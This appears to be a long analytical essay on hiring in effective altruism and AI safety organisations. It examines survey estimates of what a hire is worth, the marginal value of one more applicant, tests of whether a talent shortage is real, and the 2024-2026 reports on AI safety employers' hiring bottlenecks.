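In a comment on the October post, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff offered a simple model. Suppose an organization spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. One more hire who adds $1 million of value would increase its impact by only 10%, and senior managers may have something better to do than look for that person. So the organization hires slowly, but a job seeker who joins would still do $1 million of good.

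Alex, a commenter who had recruited for an employer outside effective altruism, rejected the last step. If the would-be hire earned to give instead, the world would not be $1 million worse off, because the managers would be free to do other things. If they could produce $950,000 of value in the time that hiring takes, the hire would add only $50,000 and would give up whatever they could have donated from a better-paid job. Alex thought that if organizations balanced hiring and other work about right, one more hire would add roughly nothing beyond what managers could otherwise do.

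The staff member agreed that expensive hiring is a reason to prefer earning to give. But he warned that subtracting every alternative becomes confusing, since every action except the best one then has a value of zero or less. That is true, but an applicant comparing a job with donating still needs to subtract the value of the managers' time from the $1 million, because donating takes up almost none of it. Alex concluded that the figures, even if accurate, were not much use for comparing options.

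### Mistaken estimates

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours returned to the subject in some rough notes titled *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* It gave four explanations, which can all be partly true, and left open which matters most. The simplest, which it thought "pretty likely", is that the leaders were wrong.

Leaders could be wrong in two ways. They might say they would refuse $3 million but accept it if someone offered it. Or they might refuse it and be wrong to, because the colleague contributes less than they think.

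Most leaders seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. It's much easier to imagine losing a colleague than to imagine how the rest of the staff would adjust or what they might do with the money. Leaders may also have forgotten that a departure frees up the time managers spent on that person. Some had probably seen the previous year's published figures, which could have influenced their own.

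Other biases would make the figures too low. Leaders may feel awkward about naming a huge sum, or worry that it will put off donors by making donations look unimportant. They may also overlook that a junior employee can become a manager in a few years and let the organization hire more people, or that someone who leaves after three years can use the experience elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggested that much of the value of junior hires might come from these later effects. Overall, though, it thought mistakes had probably pushed the figures up.

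High figures can be plausible. 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which then had about 25 staff and moved around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. If a new researcher made GiveWell's recommendations 2% better, that would be worth $6 million over three years. 80,000 Hours used generous estimates of the costs: $100,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in management time, or $3.3 million over the same period. That leaves a net value of $2.7 million, which is close to the survey's median for a senior hire.

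But if the researcher makes the recommendations only 1% better, the benefit is $3 million and GiveWell loses $300,000 by hiring them. No manager could tell a 1% improvement from a 2% improvement in a couple of minutes, or perhaps at all. So this calculation shows that a figure in the millions is possible, but that a leader could easily be wrong by millions.

GiveWell has since grown a great deal, but the ratio has barely changed. In a job advertisement, GiveWell (2026) said it had directed more than $400 million in 2025 and had passed 100 employees early in 2026, which is still about $4 million per employee. This average doesn't measure how much money GiveWell would have directed without its hundredth employee.

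### Large differences between hires

An organization may also give a high figure because the person it hired is much better than the next-best candidate. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with an example of three possible hires, ignoring salaries. Each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, which the organization values at $100,000 a year.

| Possible hire | Work produced per year | Management time | Value added per year |
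|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value. C does $100,000 of useful work a year, but the organization gains nothing by hiring C. A manager can therefore reject C without thinking that C is bad at the job, which explains part of what puzzled the critics.

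The example also shows why having a second-choice candidate may barely lower the value a leader puts on a hire. The organization loses $150,000 over three years if A leaves and nobody takes over, and it still loses $120,000 if B takes over, because most of what B produces only makes up for the manager's time.

How much supervision a hire needs matters as much as how much they produce. 80,000 Hours noted that an independent employee might need almost no management, while a poor fit could need a huge amount. If C needed only half as much of the manager's time as A, C would add $50,000 a year, the same as A. An applicant like C might therefore do better to show that they need little supervision than that they would produce more.

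80,000 Hours cited claims that some researchers produce 100 times as much as others. It also pointed out that the gaps between people are largest at the extremes. Among 100 people with normally distributed heights, the gap between the tallest and the second tallest is about as large as the gap between the 36th and the 50th. An organization that hires only its one or two best applicants is choosing from that extreme.

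But the differences can only guide a hiring decision if the employer can see them in time. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment, wrote in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that even after a long application process, in most cases his team could not judge who would fit the job until about two months into the in-person trial. agent18 counted 17 people on trial for the five posts, and reported that Open Philanthropy expected several of those it rejected to excel there later. That suggests the gap between the last person hired and the first person rejected was small, or at least hard to see. The dollar value a leader puts on a successful hire may therefore reflect good luck as well as good selection.

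Hurford's experience supports the same conclusion. In the comments under the survey announcement, an 80,000 Hours staff member said he saw large differences in the expected impact of potential hires and was surprised that Hurford didn't. Hurford replied that he did, but that he also saw many applicants who would be worth hiring even after allowing for all the costs.

Another commenter in that discussion showed how an application can be worth far less to the employer than to the world. Suppose the best applicant would produce $500,000 of value a year and the second best $400,000, after all costs. The employer should pay at most $100,000 a year to have the better one apply. But if the runner-up then finds other work that is nearly as valuable, the world gains almost $500,000 a year from the better one's application. The commenter had once assumed that runners-up found such work, but by October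 2018 he thought it more likely than not that they would be unemployed for a long time, or keep their old jobs and donate modest sums. In that case, the better applicant's contribution is much closer to $100,000 a year.

### Easy fundraising

A high figure can also mean that the organization doesn't value extra money much. If it can raise funds whenever it wants to expand, another $3 million may sit in the bank. Its leader will then turn down $3 million to keep almost any useful colleague. 80,000 Hours wrote that if leaders answered for this reason, their answers are very poor evidence of how valuable the staff are.

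In theory, a leader who cared about the whole world would count the good that surplus money could do if passed on to another organization. 80,000 Hours doubted that many leaders had thought of this, since the question was about compensating their own organization.

Some evidence supports this explanation. When leaders estimated in 2017 how much more good they would do with twice the funding, the 10th percentile answer was 4% and the 90th was 71%. An organization that would do only 4% more good with twice the money should be willing to turn down a very large gift to keep a competent administrator. Hurford and Behar, who felt short of money, were the ones who found the dollar figures strange.

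The results that 80,000 Hours published give some reason to doubt that easy fundraising fully explains the high figures. Leaders' average rating for lack of funding was slightly higher in 2018 than in 2017. If easy fundraising explained the figures, a growing shortage of money should have lowered them, but the median for a senior hire tripled. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the respondents and the wording of the question had both changed.

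### Hiring costs already paid

An existing employee is worth more to an organization than an equally good applicant, because the organization has already spent the time to hire them. For example, 80,000 Hours supposed that hiring someone takes a month of senior staff time, worth $100,000 to the organization. The employee would then be worth $100,000 more than the applicant.

That would account for more than a fifth of the junior median in 2018, but only about 3% of the senior median. To explain the senior figures, the cost of hiring would have to be many times higher, or the delay would have to be very damaging. Delay could be very damaging, because search, selection and training can take over a year, and the organization has to start again if the new person is a poor fit. If a post stays empty for half of the three years, the organization loses half the work a good employee would have done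 in that time.

The change of wording between the two surveys allows a rough test of whether hiring costs explain the high figures. In the 2017 scenario the organization had not yet trained the person, so it would lose less of what it had already spent. The medians were lower that year, at $1 million and $250,000, but still far above most salaries, so hiring costs can't be the whole explanation. The lower medians are also only weak evidence that hiring costs mattered, because the respondents changed and many may not have noticed the exact wording. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff said in the October discussion that he did not think hiring costs were the main reason for the high figures.

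If hiring costs do matter, the lesson for job seekers is almost the opposite of what the dollar figures suggest. These costs are high because managers have so little time to choose and train people, and an extra applicant uses up some of that time.

### Who can use the figures

80,000 Hours concluded that leaders really thought their recent hires were very valuable, plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation every year. But it advised job seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise numbers, though it thought the figures had some relevance to two small groups.

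Suppose a research assistant who recently joined one of the surveyed organizations is thinking of leaving for a bank to donate part of the new salary to that organization. If the employer's answer matched the 2018 junior median, the assistant would have to donate about $150,000 a year to make up for leaving. Few people could donate that much, so the assistant should probably stay. But as a member of 80,000 Hours' staff acknowledged in the October discussion, asking the manager would be better than relying on a median from other organizations. The figure also doesn't measure the value of donating to a different organization, which might need the money far more.

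The other group is choosing between working for an organization and earning money to donate to it. For them, a high figure is mainly a reason to consider a third option, donating to a project that needs money more.

In October 2018, 80,000 Hours said the survey's dollar values were most relevant to people with a job offer. Alex objected that an employer making an offer still faces most of the costs and risks of a new hire, such as training and the chance of a bad fit. The staff member who wrote the question replied that employers have incurred about half the costs by then, depending on whether there had been a trial period, and agreed that the figures were "not quite right" for this group. Someone with an offer should use a lower number than the survey's, but nobody has measured how much lower. The figures apply even less to people still deciding whether to apply, since they also have to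 allow for the chance of rejection.

### The question 80,000 Hours drafted as a replacement

At the end of its 2019 notes, 80,000 Hours drafted a question that it hoped would be more useful but had not yet tested. The leader imagines being about to make the next junior or senior hire when a genie offers a choice. The genie can create a new applicant who is better than the next best applicant by the same percentage as the leader's last hire seemed to be during selection. Or the genie can give $X to whichever organizations or people the leader names, to improve the world as much as possible. The leader says what value of X would make the two options equally good.

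The draft addresses several faults in the old question. The leader judges an applicant as they looked before being hired, so training and good luck no longer count. The leader also explicitly compares them with the next best applicant. Because the money can go anywhere, a well-funded organization has no reason to name a huge sum. Finally, the leader has to count what the applicant does for the rest of their life, including work for other employers.

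80,000 Hours also listed problems with this question. People answer more reliably about real colleagues than imaginary ones, and a question with so many conditions is hard to answer by intuition. Leaders must also remember how far ahead their last hire seemed at the time, the kind of recollection the old question was meant to avoid.

Behar argued for dropping such questions altogether. In a May 2019 comment on the October post, he suggested asking organizations how hard they find it to fill roles, how their pay compares with what staff could earn elsewhere, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. Managers could answer most of these questions from their records. The answers would show a job seeker whether an employer was struggling to fill a particular kind of job and what it was prepared to pay, but not how much good a hire does.

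## Working out what one more applicant would add

An organization can need analysts badly and still gain almost nothing when one more good analyst applies. If several strong people have already applied, someone will do the work either way, and the extra applicant can only change who does it. To work out what applying would achieve, a job seeker has to know how many places there are and who else wants them, as well as what the organization needs.

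### The three prices leaders gave in 2024

In the 2024 survey of Meta Coordination Forum attendees, Rethink Priorities asked for three monetary values, including one for the difference between one applicant and the next. For the first two, respondents imagined a typical hiring round for a junior or senior post. For the third, they imagined a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire, and said how much money the whole community would need to receive, for example through a large funder, to make up for that person not joining.

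| What respondents priced | Mean for a junior hire | Mean for a senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled instead of empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| An equivalent person joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Only the top row allows for a competing applicant. Subtracting it from the middle row gives the value of hiring the second choice rather than nobody. Rethink Priorities put this at $189,667 on average for a junior post and $994,722 for a senior one. (The junior figure is slightly higher than the table implies, perhaps because some people skipped a question.) So an organization would get about two-thirds of the value of filling a post even if its first choice had never applied. The median respondent thought the first choice mattered even less, valuing a filled junior post at five times the difference between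 the first and second choices, and a filled senior post at four times the difference.

The answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few high answers pulled up the means. Rethink Priorities preferred means because they suit estimates of the total value of many hires, but warned that they can far exceed the value of a typical hire. The median value of a junior second choice was $95,000, half the mean.

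Rethink Priorities suggested that $95,000 might barely cover the cost of making a hire, in which case it would often not be worth hiring the second choice. That depends on whether respondents had already subtracted the salary, which an organization saves by leaving the post empty. If they had, subtracting it again would count it twice.

The questions about a hiring round also leave out how long the post would stay empty and how long the hire would stay. The mean of $272,222 is the loss for one year if a leader imagined a one-year gap before the next round, but only about $54,000 a year if the leader imagined five years. Respondents said these questions were particularly hard to understand, although Rethink Priorities had simplified them since earlier surveys. The means are therefore much less precise than they look. They are lower than the means from 2017 and 2018, as one would expect, because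 respondents to those surveys priced the loss of an existing colleague for three years.

### A 5% chance of a junior job

Suppose someone has a 5% chance of being the first choice for a junior post. If they are, the organization hires them instead of its next choice and gains $88,737, if the average answer is right. Otherwise, it hires the same person it would have hired without their application. The application is therefore worth 5% of $88,737, or about $4,400.

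The $272,222 is about 60 times the value of applying. Multiplying it by 5% gives $13,600, which is still three times too high because it assumes that the post would otherwise stay empty.

Each of 20 equally promising applicants would have a 5% chance. With 300 applicants, each would have a third of 1%, and the expected gain would fall to about $300. It would probably fall further, because if ability varies the way height does, the best two out of 300 are closer in ability than the best two out of 20.

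agent18, in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, another version of the blog post quoted earlier, did a similar calculation for GiveWell. A junior researcher there might move $2.4 million to good charities if nobody else could do the job. If the researcher is 10% better than the next candidate, the figure is $244,000.

The $4,400 is too low if the employer might otherwise hire nobody. If no other applicant is good enough in three rounds out of ten, a successful applicant adds $88,737 in seven of those rounds and $272,222 in the other three, an average of about $144,000. A 5% chance of that is worth $7,200. The $4,400 is too high if employers can't tell who is best, because it relies on their judgement that the first choice is better.

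Even $4,400 is a good return on an application that takes four hours, but a year of full-time study would return only about $2 an hour if it were useful for just that one post. Someone who reads about a talent gap may therefore be right to apply, even if retraining wouldn't be worthwhile.

### When a displaced runner-up raises the figure

The calculation so far includes only the employer's gain. If the new applicant gets the job, the runner-up is free to work elsewhere, and the value of that work is also part of what the applicant adds. The commenter quoted earlier, who compared applicants worth $500,000 and $400,000 a year, reasoned this way.

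According to the table, the runner-up in the junior example would have added about $183,500 in the post. If the runner-up finds equally valuable work that nobody else would have done, the successful applicant has in effect added the whole $272,222, and a 5% chance of getting the job is worth $13,600. If the runner-up's other work is half as valuable, the chance is worth $9,000. If the runner-up finds nothing useful, it is worth $4,400 again. So in this example displacement can at most triple the $4,400 figure, because the applicant still has only a 5% chance of getting the job.

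The hardest condition to meet is that nobody else would have done the work. A runner-up who wins another competitive post displaces someone else, who may then displace a third person. If the chain ends with someone taking a post that would have stayed empty, nearly all the value is new. If it ends with someone who gives up and returns to their old career, the gain is only the sum of the small differences between each person and the one they displaced.

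Displacement therefore adds most when near-miss applicants could fill empty posts elsewhere. It can't be used to prove that a field is short of people, because it adds much only if the field already has a shortage.

Evidence on what happens to runners-up is mostly anecdotal. Defenders of the argument say that people who narrowly miss one job often get another offer at about the same time, and that employers recommend them to each other. After its 2018 recruitment, Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers, though Muehlhauser wrote his account too early to know how many had found jobs. Others reply that someone who narrowly misses one job may narrowly miss several more, and may become discouraged during a long search.

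### A $2 million budget for one recruit

Rethink Priorities concluded from the bottom row of the table that a project "would seem to warrant a $2,000,000 annual budget" if it brings in one person a year who is equal to a typical junior employee and would not otherwise have joined. A project with a 10% chance of doing so might seem to justify $200,000.

The $2 million is an upper limit, though, because a buyer gains nothing by paying a price that leaves them indifferent. If another project could find an equally good person for $50,000, a funder should pay for that project first.

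The conclusion also fits badly with the rest of the survey. The same leaders valued a junior second-choice candidate at an average of about $190,000 to their organization, and that person has already applied. If another person of roughly this standard is worth $2 million to the community, the obvious way to gain one is to pay for a second post. Rethink Priorities found that the typical respondent valued a person's lifetime contribution, including work for later employers, at about five times what the person was worth to the organization hiring them. It could answer that the larger figure covers this lifetime contribution, but the runner-up also has the rest of a career ahead.

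The respondents put a dollar value on a person's potential, but that potential is worth little unless an organization has room to hire them. Suppose the recruit takes a job that would have gone to a similar runner-up, who then leaves the field. Using the survey's mean answers, only about a third of the recruit's value is new, which reduces $2 million to roughly $660,000. If half of such recruits never find a job, the average falls to $330,000. These figures are illustrations, but they show how much the proposed budget depends on the number of jobs, which wasn't part of the question.

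A typical hire is also the best of a round of applicants. A project might have to bring in 20 ordinary applicants to find one person that good, so funders shouldn't multiply $2 million by the number of people who sign up. The argument for a large budget is strongest where employers keep failing to fill posts, because a suitable recruit there wouldn't displace anyone.

### Openings and rejections in 2018 and 2019

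In its 2019 notes on the value of hires, 80,000 Hours estimated that 20 to 40 positions a year opened at the 20 or so effective altruist organizations. Fewer than 10% of applications succeeded, sometimes far fewer. Together, these organizations had fewer openings than one large consulting firm, so 80,000 Hours advised people not to plan a career around working for them. It still thought applying could be worthwhile, and knew of people who got jobs they had almost not applied for because they thought they had no chance.

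Many more people wanted jobs at effective altruist nonprofits than could get them. In one EA Survey, 688 respondents said they wanted a career in such a nonprofit, though they could choose more than one career path. Of all respondents, 353 had applied to such an organization and 207 worked at one.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts shows how an organization can have a real need for staff and still get plenty of good applicants. According to Muehlhauser, more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organization's mission. The process had a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired five people, one of them without a trial.

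Muehlhauser's main lesson was that Open Philanthropy had strong applicants but was weak at assessing them and putting them to work, and another strong applicant would not have solved either problem. Much of the work was new, so managers had few training materials and no finished examples to show people doing work trials. Muehlhauser thought some of these materials could take years to complete.

Yet a few extra applicants did matter. For three of the five people hired, Muehlhauser thought there was at least a 25% chance that they would not have applied without personal encouragement. Of the 58 people who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Employers might therefore gain more by approaching a few promising people than by advertising a general shortage.

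agent18 collected figures from other rounds. The Effective Altruism Foundation advertised a research post and an operations post in November 2018. Within two weeks it had 66 applicants. It interviewed ten, offered trials to four and hired two. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, went from 140 applications to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places. agent18 concluded that several organizations were not short of talent after all.

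Those numbers alone aren't enough to answer the question, since 2,000 applications might include 20 suitable people or 200. The reviewer who commented on the post objected that it mixed leaders' statements that they are short of people with data on the share of applicants they reject. The reviewer suggested testing narrower claims, such as whether employers reject most operations candidates who have two years of similar experience.

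The people who acted on the broader claims were worse off for it. agent18 spent months looking for jobs that would build useful skills and a year on an online data science course, and was about to study statistics to apply for research jobs after reading that organizations needed researchers. Another rejected applicant recalled being seriously encouraged by more than one person to apply to be chief operating officer at Open Philanthropy, a job that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

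### Applicants in 2026

The number of people training for AI safety has grown quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, reported acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish that year. It also counted 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. The acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own research, which was still unpublished, and the policy total is a guess.

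Even if each fellowship accepts only 3% of applicants, a person who applies to several can have more than a 3% chance of getting into at least one. With an independent 3% chance at each of ten, they would have a 26% chance. The chances aren't really independent, because the same strong applicants tend to win several offers, but two programmes that look alike may want different people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. At those programmes, an applicant who meets the standard would fill an empty place rather than displace someone else.

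A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. The review found no reliable recent estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety, so nobody can say how many jobs there will be for this year's fellows.

The review reports anecdotes that generalist jobs (such as operations or running training programmes) often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The picture is more mixed in interviews published in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who run organizations or help them recruit. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Others had seen applicants with impressive résumés do poor work in trials.

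The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to make the move, and seven had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an article about how hard it is to enter the field, so they probably had a harder time than other applicants typically do.

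The interviewers also estimated how much time applicants spend on a hiring round. If 500 people spend four hours each, that is 2,000 hours, all but four of them on unsuccessful applications. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $100,000. The average leader in the 2024 survey put the value of hiring their first choice for a junior role, rather than their second, at less than that.

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick (2026) asked why highly qualified people struggled to find work on problems that organizations called neglected and urgent. Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and field knowledge a job requires. He added that an organization may be unable to manage more people even when the problem needs them, and that many useful jobs are outside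 effective altruist organizations.

Another commenter compared the message to a citywide advertisement for a restaurant that runs out of tacos after 50 customers. People who crossed town for the tacos, however delicious they may be, would rather have known how many there were. A parent of small children who was trying to change careers and had not attended a top college wrote that there was no point in applying if organizations could fill every job with recent graduates of elite colleges.

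Recruiters in other fields make the same complaint. *It feels challenging to break through* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters in the wider job market found it harder to hire qualified people even as applicant numbers rose.

### The economist's test of a shortage

Economists usually look at vacancies and pay to tell whether there is a shortage of workers. If employers want more workers than will take the job at the going wage, some posts stay empty, and employers raise pay until enough people come forward or some employers drop out. A lasting shortage should therefore show up as both unfilled vacancies and rising pay.

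The reviewer of agent18's essay, quoted earlier, pointed out that many well-published researchers in other fields earn much less than $100,000. The reviewer doubted that they would refuse to switch for twice the pay, or be unable to learn a neighbouring subject in a few years, and suggested that an organization that can't afford to raise salaries is short of money.

Pay does not seem to match how much leaders say they value their staff. In 2024, the median value they gave a senior hire was four to five times that of a junior hire on every question, but Rethink Priorities thought many organizations probably had a smaller gap in pay. Either leaders exaggerated the difference, or something other than scarcity determines salaries.

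Nonprofits have reasons to keep pay flat even during a real shortage. Paying one newcomer more can mean paying everyone more, as in 80,000 Hours' example of the ten equal salaries. Donors may object to high salaries. Higher pay also attracts people who care less about the mission, and employers then have to spend time identifying them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a market for senior operations staff in which most candidates lack either experience or commitment to the mission. So flat pay at a nonprofit is only weak evidence against a shortage.

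The test also works better for some jobs than others. Organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside AI safety, so a better salary should bring in more suitable people fairly quickly. A programme manager who needs to know the field may take a long time to train, whatever the salary. The test suits AI companies better than nonprofits because AI companies compete on pay with other technology firms for many of the same engineers.

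Vacancies can understate or overstate an organization's need for applicants. An organization that can't find a director may hide the gap by promoting a researcher who takes the job out of duty. Some of the professionals interviewed in 2026 described employers that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, so a post may stay vacant for a long time because the employer is cautious.

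Nick proposed a different test, based on how technology companies hired during the COVID pandemic. They urgently wanted staff, so they expanded quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. Nick argued that AI safety organizations would do the same if they really needed people. But a large company can absorb a few bad hires more easily than a nonprofit with ten staff, as another commenter noted about Google. An employer that refuses to train people may be cautious or short of managers rather than fully staffed.

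For a job seeker, the most convincing sign of need is that an employer has advertised the same post repeatedly, raised the pay and relaxed its requirements. An employer that has done none of these things may still need people, but the applicant should ask what is stopping it from hiring.

### Why employers turn people away and still report a need

Employers can have several reasons for reporting a need while rejecting most applicants. What one more applicant would add depends heavily on which reason applies.

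| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What one more applicant would add |
|---|---|---|
| Too few able applicants | Rounds that end without a hire | Nearly the full value of the post if able, otherwise nothing |
| Poor selection | Rejected people who do well elsewhere | Less than they could, because the employer may overlook them |
| Too little supervision capacity | Good runners-up whom the employer has no room for | The difference between that person and the runner-up |

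The best evidence that able applicants are scarce concerns senior and specialized roles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations struggle to find heads of operations and chiefs of staff, and that Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring grantmakers. The fellowships with unfilled places are also evidence of scarcity, if their standards are sensible.

Poor selection would produce many of the same symptoms. The review notes that even the best assessments are only moderately correlated with job performance, and that fellowships with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Muehlhauser worried that one of Open Philanthropy's work tests gave too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas. In the discussion under Nick's post, a commenter who had talked to many mid-career professionals said that a couple of years in effective altruist jobs could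 count for more than longer experience in more responsible jobs elsewhere. Several of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had similar complaints, but rejected applicants aren't neutral judges of an employer's choices.

Employers gain less from a large pool of applicants if they select poorly. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 500 people is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is about 2.2 above it. So if selection is perfect, one commenter was wrong to argue that the best person would hardly be worse if only a tenth as many applied. But if the employer's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with real ability, the average difference between the people it picks from the two pools falls from 0.8 standard deviations to 0.4. An employer could check its selection by hiring a few people just below its usual standard and comparing their work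 with that of its normal hires.

A lack of supervision capacity best explains cases like Open Philanthropy's, where many applicants looked strong but few could start without close guidance. MATS's interviews with employers also suggest that there are few senior people who could supervise newcomers. agent18 summarizes an earlier example from 2017, when Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that much AI policy work was on hold until researchers had worked out which questions mattered. People who could do that groundwork were in great demand, but even "extremely talented people" in other parts of AI policy couldn't yet contribute directly. Although the field needed people, most extra applicants would have added nothing at that point.

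Nick replied to Barnes that if management is the limit, organizations with money should spend it on managers and training. Some have expanded quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. But experienced managers are hard to find, and an organization that hires too fast may spend more without achieving more. Someone who can manage others may therefore add more than their own work. A good head of operations, for example, can make it possible to hire several researchers.

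The explanations also reinforce each other. An employer with few supervisors will want people who can work alone, so it will reject applicants whom an employer with more supervisors would train. It will then report, accurately, that almost nobody meets its standard.

An applicant can learn from asking how the employer's last hiring round for the job ended. If the employer hired someone and was sorry to lose the runner-up, it has more able applicants than places. If it advertised twice and hired nobody, it may be short of able applicants or asking for too much. The applicant can then ask what the job pays, which requirements are essential, and who would train a new person.

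## Comparing the AI safety hiring reports of 2024 to 2026

MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot have all asked AI safety employers whom they want to hire, and their advice can seem contradictory. Barnes wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a newsletter about his survey of leaders, that people don't need ten years' experience to contribute. In its second round of interviews, MATS found that technical organizations mostly wanted experienced staff who could work with little supervision. Most of the conflict arises because the two reports cover different jobs and are based on different questions. Vacancy counts help explain part of the rest.

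### Three types of researcher

MATS's first round of interviews, in early 2024, was mostly about technical research. yams, Jones and colleagues sorted the people employers described into three types. Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger, create new research agendas, usually by linking theory to what experiments can test. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, run many experiments on existing agendas and learn quickly from the results.

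Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at managing people and projects. yams and colleagues wrote that Amplifiers staff most of the organizations that train people for the field, but they named no individual Amplifier. In a podcast interview with Haimes, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gave the example of Claire Short, who went through the MATS programme and then joined its staff as a research manager.

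Employers' priorities depended on their size and type:

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with under 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

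The AI companies had more experiments planned than people to run them. Small organizations had usually formed around one Connector's idea, so a second Connector would have had little to do, and the founders could still manage everyone themselves. Once an organization had around 20 staff, the founders could no longer do this, and Amplifiers became the priority. A project manager rejected by a team of six may therefore be a good fit for a team of 20. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on existing agendas. University researchers also wanted Iterators most, though they were more interested in Connectors than the companies and small organizations were.

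A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, objected to the first row. The team considered managers its most important hires, had struggled to find them, and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. yams replied that the two views were compatible, because one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a new safety team needs one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. But yams also estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of a team's output. That makes a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organization couldn't otherwise have hired the team.

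To decide how many people of each type to admit, a training programme needs to know how many of each type employers want to hire. For a job seeker who could become either an Iterator or a manager, it also matters how much they would contribute in the job. There are probably more jobs for Iterators, but a good manager may contribute more in each one.

yams and colleagues left governance organizations out of the table because they had interviewed too few of them. They also said little about people who might found new organizations. One commenter compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. An existing organization already has its founder, so low demand for Connectors there doesn't show that the field has enough founders.

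The project began as a check on the common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders. yams and colleagues found this partly true, mostly at mid-sized organizations, but even there people skills often mattered more than research insight. Several growing organizations said people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These organizations preferred to hire someone cooperative who knew a little about AI safety.

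### Too few people to supervise newcomers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed people at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The interviewees said that many able junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but there were too few senior researchers to train them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the supervision gets worse, even if the organization has money for more salaries.

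Suppose an organization has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. A thirteenth junior would take supervision time away from the other 12, however able that person is. A fifth senior researcher would do their own research and could supervise three more juniors.

Employers in this position look for people who can set their own direction, because they have no time to train anyone or to deal with a hiring mistake. Fast growth makes the problem worse. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide for managers and operations staff, mentions a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year, which would make about half of its staff newcomers even if nobody left.

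According to MATS, the strongest evidence in an applicant's favour is having worked directly with the employer or with a colleague whose judgement the employer trusts, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. References from professors count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted training programmes to give each participant a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as speed, independence and research taste (a sense of which research is worth doing).

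This way of hiring makes sense for the employer but disadvantages outsiders. An excellent engineer who has never worked with anyone in AI safety can't get a reference from someone the employer knows. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts or consulting are an underused way for applicants to build a track record.

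The hiring managers BlueDot spoke to also wanted people who could lead work independently and start at once. These managers worked in technical research, policy and communications, at organizations with fewer than 50 staff that couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. BlueDot illustrated their needs with four profiles, each combining several employers' answers. One describes an engineer who can turn a vague request into a working system, and another describes a policy lead who has worked directly with government. Three profiles describe only leads, and the fourth describes both a lead and an engineer who doesn't manage others. The profiles therefore don't show what employers would accept in an assistant.

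Several other people in the field have described the same limit. Kidd told Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety, and Barnes mentioned a lack of management capacity in his reply to Nick. These accounts aren't fully independent, since Kidd helped guide the late 2025 MATS report and the organizations publishing these reports may have spoken to many of the same employers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion but bases it on MATS and BlueDot. Anthropic's interpretability team gives the most direct evidence, since it was describing its own vacancies.

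MATS found that some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring. AI companies do safety research and also build its results into their products. They fill most of the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so an outside applicant may be a good enough engineer and still be at a disadvantage.

### Operations, grantmaking and governance

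80,000 Hours did not publish how many of the 38 leaders in its 2025 survey named each of the hard-to-find groups listed earlier, such as Mandarin speakers and chiefs of staff (who take on part of an executive's work). It thought these backgrounds may be especially valuable when combined with knowledge of AI safety, so speaking Mandarin alone may not make someone the kind of applicant that organizations struggle to find.

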